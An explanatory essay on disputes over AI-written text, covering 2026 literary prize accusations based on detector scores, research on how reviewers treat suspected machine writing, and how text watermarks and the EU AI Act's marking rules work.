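Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean section of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Two days after the announcement in May, another writer posted on social media that the story seemed AI-generated, and a second user ran it through the detector Pangram. The result was 100% AI, according to Pangram. The magazine Granta, which had published the winning stories online, asked the chatbot Claude about the story. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that Claude's answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The answer also included a few passages that did not fit this conclusion, and Rausing wrote that "perhaps we never will know".

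The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used a detector. Its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the entries are unpublished, so giving them to a detector would raise problems of consent and ownership. Farook added that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI, and that the prize had to operate on a "principle of trust". Three days later Farook promised a full review.

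The review took about a month. The Foundation interviewed all the regional winners about how they had worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. In June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, he said he had completed six or seven drafts and often dictated to his phone, refining each line before starting the next.

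The Foundation had evidence that neither Pangram nor Claude could see, and its conclusion cleared Nazir. The review had weaknesses, though. The Foundation was checking its own prize, after publicly standing by the writers' assurances, and its statement lists the kinds of evidence without describing what any writer's files contained. Its objection to putting unpublished work through a detector also hardly applied to stories that Granta had already published. (Running one would have added little, since everybody involved already knew about the flag.)

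The accusation still led Granta to stop publishing the prize's winners. The Commonwealth Foundation has also put off opening the 2027 competition until January to review its rules, as it explains in *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*.

The Caine Prize for African Writing went through much the same process that autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denies using AI. Investigators spent a month examining his drafts and timestamps, established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) quotes *The Atlantic*'s defence of its article, which was that Pangram had classified the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human, so the public had an interest in knowing about this one.

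That comparison is weaker than it may seem, because 25 results without a false positive are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 12%, by the rule of thumb for tests without mistakes. Tests on thousands of old documents are a much better reason to take Pangram's flags seriously, but they can't show who wrote a particular story.

NPR also notes that the writers caught up in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the accusations racist. Falade, who is black, believes his race contributed to the scrutiny of his book. Pangram has done well in tests on non-native English, but even a detector that is equally accurate for all writers can lead to more false accusations against one group if people test that group's work more often. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one story in 1,000. If accusers test 10,000 stories by black writers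 and 1,000 by white writers, they will falsely accuse about ten black writers and one white writer.

Inquiries can also go against the writer. In September 2026 the publishers of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, defended him against accusations that he had used AI in his first novel, according to Stargardter and Cheng (2026) in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*. Orélien denies using AI. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, investigated and dropped the book from their longlist. A month later his Quebec publisher cut ties with him, citing what it says is evidence of AI use, according to Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) in *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards to losing his publisher*.

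### Why a reviewer may leave the mistake in place

People often propose human review as the remedy for a detector's mistakes. It works only if the reviewer is able and willing to disagree with the detector.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 human-written essays through a detector, which wrongly flags 100 of them, a false-positive rate of 1%. A reviewer who judges the flagged essays independently clears 90, so 10 honest students still face an accusation and the rate falls to 0.1%. A reviewer swayed by the detector's score clears only 20, so 80 students still face an accusation and the rate is 0.8%, little better than the detector's own.

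A review also has to uphold the correct flags. If it only had to overturn the wrong ones, the university could clear everybody. Suppose a machine wrote another 1,000 essays and the detector flags 950 of them. The independent reviewer mistakenly clears a fifth of those, and the swayed reviewer clears a tenth.

| Process | Human essays still accused | Machine essays still accused | Accusations that are right |
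|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100 | 950 | 90.5% |
| Detector, then swayed reviewer | 80 | 855 | 91.4% |
| Detector, then independent reviewer | 10 | 760 | 98.7% |

An accusation is hardly more likely to be right after the swayed review than before, although a committee would probably treat it as confirmed by two sources. The independent review makes accusations much more reliable but wrongly clears 190 of the flagged machine essays.

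These numbers are invented, but experiments suggest that seeing a score changes how people judge a text. In Du, Liu and Xian's experiment, teachers gave the same paper lower marks when they saw a high score. In sixteen experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, with more than 27,000 readers, people rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine wrote them, mainly because the work then seemed less authentic. Trace & Address' *Defending the Human* (2026), an essay on accused writers, cites these results as a reason not to publish detector scores. The experiments measured opinions of the work, not decisions about whether to overturn a detector's verdict, so they don't show how many of the 100 honest students a real reviewer would clear.

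Experience on the job may not help reviewers. In the example above, a reviewer who agreed with every flag would be right nine times out of ten and would seldom learn which flags were wrong. The 100 wrongly flagged essays are also likely to be unusually hard to judge, because they are the human essays that looked most like machine writing to the detector. A reviewer who relies on similar features will tend to make the same mistake.

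A university can easily improve some of this by having reviewers read each essay before they see its score, and by mixing in unflagged essays so that reviewers can't assume every essay is suspect. It can also have someone new hear the appeal, which Adelphi did not do. But whatever the procedure, a reviewer who has only the finished essay will still judge most cases poorly, and needs evidence of how the writer produced the text.

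### Who has to prove what

Adelphi's rules require a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that the student more likely than not broke the rules. In the example above, 90.5% of flags are right, so every flag would meet that standard without any review, and the university would punish 100 innocent students. A standard of proof therefore protects students only if the university also requires some evidence besides the score.

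Outside universities, accused writers may have to prove that they wrote the work themselves. Plagiarism Today calls authors in 2026 "fundamentally guilty until proven innocent" and advises them to keep notes, write in software that records a document's history, disclose any use of AI and back everything up. Each kind of evidence can help an honest writer but can also mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
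|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | How the ideas and wording developed | Chatbots can produce drafts too, and many honest writers delete theirs |
| Version history and timestamps | When each passage appeared and how long the writer worked | A person can retype a chatbot's text, and dictated passages may look pasted in |
| Oral questioning | Whether the writer can explain the choices in the text | Honest people forget or panic, and a dishonest one can study the text first |
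| A tutor or editor | Who helped, and with what | The helper may have seen only part of the work |
| Another detector's result | Whether different software agrees | The program may be unreliable, and either side can pick the one that suits it |

WhosWho.mt reports that John Edward DeMicoli, a Maltese writer whom the Commonwealth review also cleared, thinks documents showing how a story developed should carry far more weight than a detector's result. This is a strong argument for long works. A writer would have to fake 27 hours of drafting before anyone had made an accusation, and doing so in software that records changes would take real effort. The argument is weaker for a short essay, which is much easier to retype from a chatbot's answer in a plausible time.

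A good record is much stronger evidence for a writer than a missing record is against one. Suppose that 40% of honest writers could produce a convincing history of their work, and that 5% of dishonest ones could fake one. Producing a history would then cut the odds of machine authorship to an eighth of what they were (5% divided by 40%). Failing to produce one would multiply them by only about 1.6 (95% divided by 60%), because most honest writers would fail too. An institution that treated missing drafts as proof would therefore punish honest writers who hadn't kept theirs.

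Dictating to a phone, as Nazir did, may leave fewer traces than typing in a word processor. A student who writes by hand may have good drafts but no timestamps. An institution that wants version histories should ask for them before the work begins, and accept other records from people who can't supply them. Certificates of human authorship are another attempt to provide proof in advance.

An advantage of oral questioning is that even a writer who kept no records can take part. But questions about tools can mislead, as the dispute over Newby's meeting shows. A student who used Grammarly only to correct commas may answer yes to "Did you use Grammarly?" Some autistic students may also do badly in an unexpected interview about a suspected offence, so it would be fairer to send the questions in advance and let an adviser attend.

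### A prompt for inquiry, or no detector at all

Turnitin advises weighing its AI detector's score against other evidence, which makes the score a reason to investigate. Some universities prefer not to use the detector at all. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned it off in August 2023. The university calculated that even at Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the year before.

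The case for using a detector to start an inquiry has grown stronger since then, because the best products now flag far less than 1% of human texts. Without software, teachers would still suspect students, and ordinary readers accuse honest writers much more often than a good detector does. A clean result can also protect a student whose teacher is suspicious. Even Farook, who kept detectors out of the Commonwealth review, accepts that they can be useful indicators, though not conclusive evidence. The Foundation has begun discussing with other organisations how prizes might use them. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, told KERA that she expects publishers to combine software with human judgment and a closer relationship with the author.

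Supporters of a ban can reply that institutions do not reliably limit the weight they give a detector's score. Adelphi had a written code, an integrity officer and an appeal, but the 100% score still led to a finding that a court called "devoid of reason". Teachers can't forget a percentage once they have seen it. Many schools use weaker software than the products that do best in tests, and even the best products can flag AI polishing that a teacher has allowed. For unpublished fiction, supporters can also cite the Foundation's objection about consent.

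A ban binds only the institution, which is a serious limit. The Commonwealth Foundation used no detector, but strangers ran the winning story through one. In late November 2026 the same thing happened to two winners of literary prizes run by the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. An independent newsletter, which called its own evidence "circumstantial", reported that Pangram had classified a story and a poem as 100% AI. The poet, Adam Keith Johnston, denies using AI and has offered to cooperate with any review. The author of the story has not responded publicly, and nobody has established how either work was written.

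The CBC bans machine-written entries and can disqualify writers who don't give "adequate proof" that they are eligible. As Trace & Address points out, the CBC's rules don't specify what would prove human authorship, who may ask for proof or what would justify asking. By 7 December, the CBC had not announced a review. Prize organisers and universities will have to answer those questions whether or not they use detectors themselves, and it is fairer to do so before they know whose work is in dispute.

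The strongest case for detectors is in confidential use, where a flag leads someone to ask for drafts and talk to the writer before anyone decides anything. Publishing a score removes most of that protection. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the detector even though the Caine Prize cleared him. Johnston based his poem on his experience of his mother's death, and has had to discuss that loss in public to defend the poem.

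## Reviewers who believe a machine wrote what they are checking

Universities and prize organisers investigate authorship because it is in dispute. Most people who check other people's work are trying to answer a different question, such as whether code is safe or a complaint is true. They still form an impression of who wrote the work, and that impression can change how they check it and how much of it they believe.

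### Reviewing code

When a programmer proposes a change to shared code, called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the program. Coding agents, AI systems that can edit files and run programs, now submit pull requests too. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests from people and from agents. About half had reviewed more than 40 pull requests by AI.

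Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Before examining the code, 52.7% had high or very high trust in human work, and 15.5% had that much trust in AI work. Of all respondents, 64.9% trusted AI work less than human work, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI work more. Long experience of programming or reviewing made no clear difference to this gap.

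Respondents also based their trust in human and AI work on different things. For human work, 77.9% considered the author's track record and 72.5% considered how well the author knew that part of the program. For AI work, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the model and 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool. They also paid more attention to the size of the change when reviewing AI work.

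| What reviewers said they do | Human work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve despite a small doubt, and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask the person responsible to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
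| Run or inspect tests of difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers reported using about three kinds of check on difficult logic whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the kinds differed. They ran tests on AI work more often, yet fewer of them accepted tests as a sufficient reason to approve it. These answers are compatible because a model that misunderstands what the code should do may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass.

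The survey doesn't show whether this extra caution is well calibrated, because Rahman and colleagues did not measure code quality. But their respondents gave sensible reasons for it. Of the 158 who explained why AI work was harder to approve, 40.5% said it missed the project's context or constraints, and 29.1% said it looked right but contained hidden errors.

The survey asked about perceived authorship, and reviewers act on what they perceive even when they are mistaken. Suppose a newcomer writes a long, tidy description of a change and the reviewer takes it for an agent's work. If reviewers behave as they reported to Rahman and colleagues, a small doubt is more than twice as likely to block the change. The reviewer is also less likely to ask the newcomer for an explanation, which is the step most likely to reveal the mistake.

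That conclusion depends on self-reports. Respondents saw the two versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which encouraged them to contrast the two. They may also have pictured different work for each, such as a small fix by a colleague and a sprawling rewrite by an agent. Many came from well-known open-source projects, so the percentages may not apply to private companies.

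Experiments that change only the label give weaker and less consistent results. Rahman and colleagues describe three. In one with 37 students, reviewers accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, though the machine was an older repair tool. In another, 28 students repaired code from a language model, and those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking. In the largest, 385 developers decided whether to accept a single revision. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more faulty revisions when the code was complex. When reviewers are checking a specific piece of code, its difficulty may matter more than their beliefs about its author.

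### Editing with the source disclosed

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured how people edit a text when they know its true source. They gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each to edit. Some received the published abstracts of research papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. About half of each group learned whether a person or GPT-4o had written theirs. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their edited work, so they had a reason to improve it.

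On average, people changed 310 characters of a human-written abstract when they did not know its source and 248 when they did. For AI-written abstracts, the averages were 245 and 211, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nothing suggests that people edited more when they knew a machine had written the text. If anything, knowing that a person had written it made them edit less.

The evidence for that deference is modest. The drop for human abstracts was barely statistically significant, and the test treated each abstract as independent even though each person edited three. The two drops, of 62 and 35 characters, are also too close to show that disclosure matters more for human writing. Nobody received a false label, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence of what happens when an editor is wrong about the source.

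Reviewers who did not know the source accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups, with no significant differences. They judged each abstract against the published original.

### The replicant effect

The effect of suspicion alone is easiest to see when humans wrote every text. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how trustworthy real Airbnb hosts seemed, from 0 to 100, based on profiles the hosts had written. Some participants first watched a video of an invented AI system that could write a host's profile.

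In the first of three experiments, one group believed that AI had written all the profiles and another believed that the hosts had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6. In the second, participants believed that AI had written only some of the profiles, and the more strongly they suspected AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

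For the third experiment, the researchers chose profiles that earlier readers had found especially human-like or AI-like and randomly assigned participants to four groups. The averages below come from their statistical model.

| What participants believed | Trust in hosts with human-like profiles | Trust in hosts with AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 |
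| AI wrote some, and none had labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, and labels showed which | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first rated how likely each was to be AI | 69.4 | 66.2 |

The hosts with AI-like profiles began slightly ahead in trust but fell behind in every group that believed AI was involved, losing between three and five points relative to the other hosts. The gap was much larger when the last group's profiles were sorted by participants' own verdicts. Those they called "definitely human-written" averaged 78.3 for trust, and those they called "definitely AI-generated" averaged 61.7. But a vague profile might make a reader both distrust the host and suspect AI, so the three-to-five-point loss is a better estimate of the effect of suspicion itself.

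Participants rarely complained that the supposedly AI-generated profiles were inaccurate. They said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and some thought that a host who used AI must be lazy. They therefore trusted the host less as a person. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), other researchers have found the effect in chats, online dating and email.

The first experiment also suggests that people distrust machine text when they can contrast it with human text, rather than whenever they meet it. People who read job applications, code or complaints now normally see both.

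### Penalties for disclosure and for a false label

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less for admitting to AI use. Admitting it lowered trust in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. In the later experiments, people were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their AI use.

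That last result is bad news for a falsely accused writer. If the writer truthfully denies using AI and a stranger then publishes a high detector score, readers who believe the score will think the writer has been exposed. The writer would probably lose less trust by confessing falsely than by telling the truth. Schilke and Reimann did not test false accusations, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* also raises the possibility that the penalty will shrink as AI use becomes more ordinary.

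Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested false labels. They showed news headlines in the style of Facebook posts to 1,976 Americans and, in one group, labeled some human-written headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". This lowered the headlines' perceived accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and people's willingness to share them by 3.6 points.

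These effects are small. Labelling a headline as false lowered its ratings by 9.3 points, more than three times as much as an AI label did on average. But the AI label lowered the ratings of true headlines about as much as those of false ones, so it made people more sceptical without helping them find errors.

In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that the label had no clear effect when they explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Without an explanation, people reacted much as they did when told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Readers will therefore tend to assume that a person whose work carries the label by mistake did none of it.

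The penalty also depends on what people are judging, since they can think less of an author and still accept the argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-generated made no difference, even though most people believed the label, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to rate a text's author before and after learning that AI had written some of it. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, such as a letter of thanks.

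### Too much suspicion and too little

Most of these participants had heard that AI might be involved, but people who haven't may not think of it at all. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar describes two experiments, run with Jiaqi Zhu, in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages such as an emailed apology. Those who knew AI had written a message called the sender lazy or insincere, but those told nothing about the author were as positive as those who believed a person had written it.

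People who often used AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which reports the first experiment, found that 46% of its 647 participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. All the messages in these experiments were machine-made, so the results show how readily people miss AI text but not how often they wrongly accuse human writers of using AI.

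Molnar contrasts these readers with university instructors, whose job now includes watching for AI. In PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar says their vigilance can become "full-on paranoia" and that some instructors see AI in writing that may be entirely human. The same instructor might suspect AI in every tidy essay at work but never in a friend's long apology.

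Both habits can persist because growing more suspicious doesn't make an untrained reader better at telling human from machine prose. After a warning, such a reader may suspect many human writers and still miss much of the machine text.

A general warning may also shift trust from some writers to others without reducing it overall. Zhu and Molnar's participants still formed very positive impressions when they knew that AI might have written a message, while Jakesch and colleagues' participants seemed to react to a similar warning. But the profile ratings did not fall on average when people believed that AI had written some of the profiles and saw no labels. Ratings rose slightly for hosts with human-like profiles, though the rise was small enough to be chance, and fell slightly for hosts with AI-like profiles. Average impressions alone would not show such a change.

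Unnoticed AI help can even make a writer more credible. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs about political questions, then edit an AI version until it reflected their views. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. With AI help, writers seemed more confident, better informed and better educated, and another group of readers trusted them more. Because revealing the same help can lower trust, writers have a reason to hide it, and suspicion may do the most harm to honest writers whose style attracts it.

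### What the mistakes cost a checker

Suppose a safety regulator receives 1,000 reports of possible hazards, and a machine wrote 200 of them. The table compares an official who suspects nothing, one who flags half the reports at random, and one who correctly flags 90% of the machine-written reports and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones.

| | Suspects nothing | Guesses | Discriminates well |
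|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 0 | 500 | 220 |
| Machine-made reports flagged | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| Human reports flagged | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Machine-made reports that pass | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Flags that are right | – | 20% | 82% |

For the official who guesses, a flag means nothing. One flagged report in five is machine-made, the same proportion as in the whole collection.

Checking each flagged report might take an extra half hour. The guessing official would then spend 250 hours on these checks, 200 of them on reports by people. The official who is good at telling the two apart would spend 110 hours, 20 of them on reports by people, and would catch 80 more machine-written reports than the guessing official.

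Discarding flagged reports is worse than checking them too thoroughly. If 80 of the 800 human reports describe a real and serious hazard, the guessing official would discard about 40 of them, and the better official would discard about four. Even a correct flag is a poor reason to discard a report, because someone who found a real gas leak may have asked a chatbot to write it up.

An official who doesn't suspect machine text gives it the trust they normally give a person. They may assume, for example, that the writer visited the site or would be embarrassed by an error. Readers might also trust unflagged text more when other text is flagged. Altay and Gilardi tested for this using AI labels on headlines and found no significant change in how people rated the unlabelled ones.

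An official who is good at telling machine-made reports from human ones would still leave many errors unflagged, because authorship is only a rough guide to mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the human reports and 15% of the machine-made ones contain a serious error. That makes 40 errors in the human reports and 30 in the machine-made ones. The better official's 220 flags would cover about 29 of these 70 errors, nearly twice the 15 or so that 220 random picks would cover. The other 41 would be in reports that the official thinks need no special attention, and people wrote nearly all of those reports.

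These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about what happens in real oversight. The experiments measured opinions of profiles, headlines and messages, and the code reviewers described their own habits. This research shows how reviewers could come to dismiss genuine security reports, public comments or complaints for sounding machine-made, but none of it measured how often they do.

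### Whether content is enough

A reviewer could try to avoid these problems by ignoring authorship and judging only the content. This works well for claims that anyone can test. If someone reports that a certain input crashes a program, the reviewer can try that input, no matter who or what wrote the report. In the survey of code reviewers, missing or weak tests were about as likely to make people stop reviewing human work (47.7%) as AI work (46.9%), so some technical standards already apply equally to both.

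But reviewers can't test everything, so they use what they know of an author to decide how much to test. A programmer with ten years of sound work on a system has earned a lighter check. A long, detailed report used to show that somebody had spent time on it, but reviewers can't safely assume that any more. Molnar says employers have begun to discount cover letters for this reason and rely more on personal recommendations. Reviewers who ignored authorship completely would lose useful information about who has already checked the work and who can answer questions about it.

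Reviewers can get some of that information without guessing who wrote the text. Rahman and colleagues asked which documents would most help a review. The share choosing a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human work to 33.9% for AI work. Having a named person to maintain the code later mattered little, and about equally, in both cases. Reviewers apparently wanted someone who understood the change, not just someone to hold responsible for it.

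A project could ask every contributor for that explanation. A programmer whose style a reviewer mistakes for a machine's could give it easily, but would find it much harder to prove that no machine helped. Someone who used an agent and understood the result could give it too. But the requirement takes time, and it would not suit a whistleblower who has to stay anonymous.

Authorship matters most when a text is evidence about the person who wrote it, as a student's essay or an apology is. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people see AI-assisted messages as less informative about the sender's moral character. That inference is reasonable if part of an apology's value lies in the effort of finding the words.

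Testimony is evidence because the witness was there. Suppose a tenant writes that the hallway smelled of gas on Tuesday night, and an investigator finds no gas on Thursday. The investigator can't tell from the text alone whether it did. The statement is worthless if a model invented it, but the tenant's observation is intact if a model only corrected the grammar. Prose style is a poor guide to which of these happened, so the investigator should ask the tenant about that night.

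But even help with the wording can mislead an investigator. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and their opinions 4.5 points more extreme. Writers could correct the AI's version, but they changed it only 23% of the time. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model worked from a complete paragraph by the writer. An investigator who treats a confident tone as a sign of a reliable witness could therefore be responding to confidence that the model added.

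In a public consultation, the number of objectors also matters. An official can judge an argument against a new road on its content, whoever drafted it, but 500 objections are evidence of local feeling only if they come from about 500 people. Discarding the ones that sound machine-made would exclude residents who used a chatbot to improve their English, and would let through a campaigner who told a model to write casually. Officials would learn more by asking a sample of the people named on the objections whether they sent them.

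## Rules that mark machine text or certify human text

An official who wants to know whether 500 residents sent their objections has to ask them, because the text alone can't show who sent it. Content authentication would make some of that asking unnecessary, because marks, signatures or records, rather than style, would show where a text came from. Governments can require AI companies to mark what their models write, and writers' organisations can certify what people write, but both approaches leave some honest people with no proof to offer when a reader doubts them.

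### How a watermark gets into prose

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but software can test for. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a well-known method in 2023. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The sorting changes from token to token, so no word is always green.

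To test a text, the software repeats the sorting with the same key and counts the green tokens. If a person wrote the text without knowing the key, each token has an even chance of being green. For T tokens, of which G are green, the test computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is how far the count exceeds the chance level, in standard deviations. Whoever runs the test sets the false-positive rate by choosing the z that counts as a match. Requiring at least 4 puts the rate at about 1 in 30,000. The table shows how much marked text the test would then catch, depending on how strongly the model favours green.

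| Length in tokens | Green tokens needed | Caught if the model picks green 60% of the time | Caught if it picks green 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 2% | 55% |
| 200 | 129 | 11% | 96% |
| 400 | 240 | 52% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 564 | 99% | over 99% |

This test has a great advantage for human writers because their style hardly affects the result. A student with a small English vocabulary writes predictable prose, but it should not contain a higher share of green tokens than anyone else's, so the test should avoid the kind of bias that made early detectors flag TOEFL essays.

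Some human text can still match. A poem with a refrain repeats the same pairs of tokens, so a pair that matches by chance can raise the score each time it recurs, unless the software counts each pair only once. Human writing that quotes a chatbot at length will carry the chatbot's mark, and somebody who works out the pattern could forge it. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false match. If 50 companies each tested a text with a false-positive rate of 1 in 30,000, about one human text in 600 would match at least one company's mark.

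Watermark detection misses machine text more often than it wrongly flags human text. A watermark works only where the model has a choice of words, so it can't mark a recital of the Declaration of Independence. Paraphrasing replaces many of the green tokens that the detector counts. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

### Signatures and records

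Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its text, such as the name of the program that made the file. To sign metadata, an AI company computes a short code from the content and uses a private key to sign that code together with a statement that AI produced the text. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company made the statement and that nobody has altered the file since.

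A valid signature almost never appears by chance, but it is easy to lose. Copying takes only the characters, so a student who pastes a chatbot's answer into a new document leaves the signed statement behind. A signature also shows only who made a statement. A novelist's signature on her manuscript proves that she vouches for it, but not how she wrote it.

An AI company can also keep a log of its models' output and search it for a disputed text. This works even if the text has lost its metadata, but a match could be misleading when the model only proofread the text. If a writer gives a chatbot her own essay and it returns the essay with three commas changed, the log will contain almost everything she wrote.

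Writing software can record when the writer typed, deleted or pasted each passage. These records can support an honest writer in a dispute over authorship, but they can also contain abandoned sentences, working hours and the names of a journalist's sources, which the writer may have good reason to keep private.

### What an unmarked text shows

Suppose half of 1,000 texts are machine-made and 80% of those carry a mark. Then 400 texts have a mark and 600 don't. The unmarked ones consist of 500 human texts and 100 machine texts, so an unmarked text is still machine-made with a probability of about 17%. If b is the base rate and m is the share of machine texts that carry a mark, then

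P(machine-made, given no mark) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)].

This leaves out false marks, which a good watermark test would make very rare.

| Machine texts that carry a mark | 10% of texts machine-made | 50% machine-made | 90% machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Marking helps honest writers in all these cases, because an unmarked text is less likely than the base rate to be machine-written. The probability falls less when people have a reason to cheat. Students who pass off a chatbot's essay as their own will try to remove the mark or choose a model that doesn't add one. If only 20% of their essays still carried the mark, an unmarked essay would have a 44% chance of being machine-written. The absence of a mark is therefore much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, even though a mark is strong evidence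 that a machine did.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates two duties for text, and the European Commission (2026) explains them in its guidelines. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems, must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must tell readers when AI has written or altered a text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest. A company that breaches either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

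Both duties began on 2 August 2026. However, an amending law gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That period has ended, so the marking duty now covers old and new systems. The guidelines took longer. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) provided that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

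Under the guidelines, text needs no mark if AI only corrected the grammar, polished the style slightly or translated it. Text that assistive technology produces from a disabled person's own words also needs no mark. Summaries do need one, as do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning. A Portuguese engineer could therefore write a report, have a model translate it and lawfully publish it unmarked, although the model chose nearly every English word. A detector might well flag that report, and the missing mark wouldn't prove that the engineer had followed the rule.

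The visible label for readers has a larger exemption. A deployer needs no label if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts, so a spell-check is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption lapses. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them.

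A newspaper can thus publish a wholly machine-written article without a label, provided an editor has really checked it. This makes sense for oversight, because readers of a report about a council decision mainly need someone to verify it and answer for mistakes. It also spares reporters from proving how they wrote each article. But readers who assume that a person wrote every unlabelled article will sometimes be wrong.

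The exemption relies heavily on publishers' own procedures. Media companies may use their existing editorial standards, as IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains. Other organisations that sign the code must write down who is responsible and how they organise reviews, but need not record each review. An editor accused of publishing unchecked AI text might therefore have a good policy but no evidence that anyone reviewed the disputed article.

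The labelling duty doesn't cover fiction, and the guidelines give AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that needs no visible label. It doesn't cover a student's essay either, because the essay isn't published. Most of the works at the centre of 2026's disputes would therefore have needed no visible label, even if a machine had written them. Their only mark would have been the provider's hidden one, if it survived.

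### What the EU's code asks of watermarks

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code that sets out how companies can meet these mandatory duties. The European Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark for it, and only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Text inside a file such as a PDF or a Word document generally needs signed metadata as well. The code also encourages recording fuller details of origin. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, interprets this to mean using C2PA and CAWG, two existing standards for such information.

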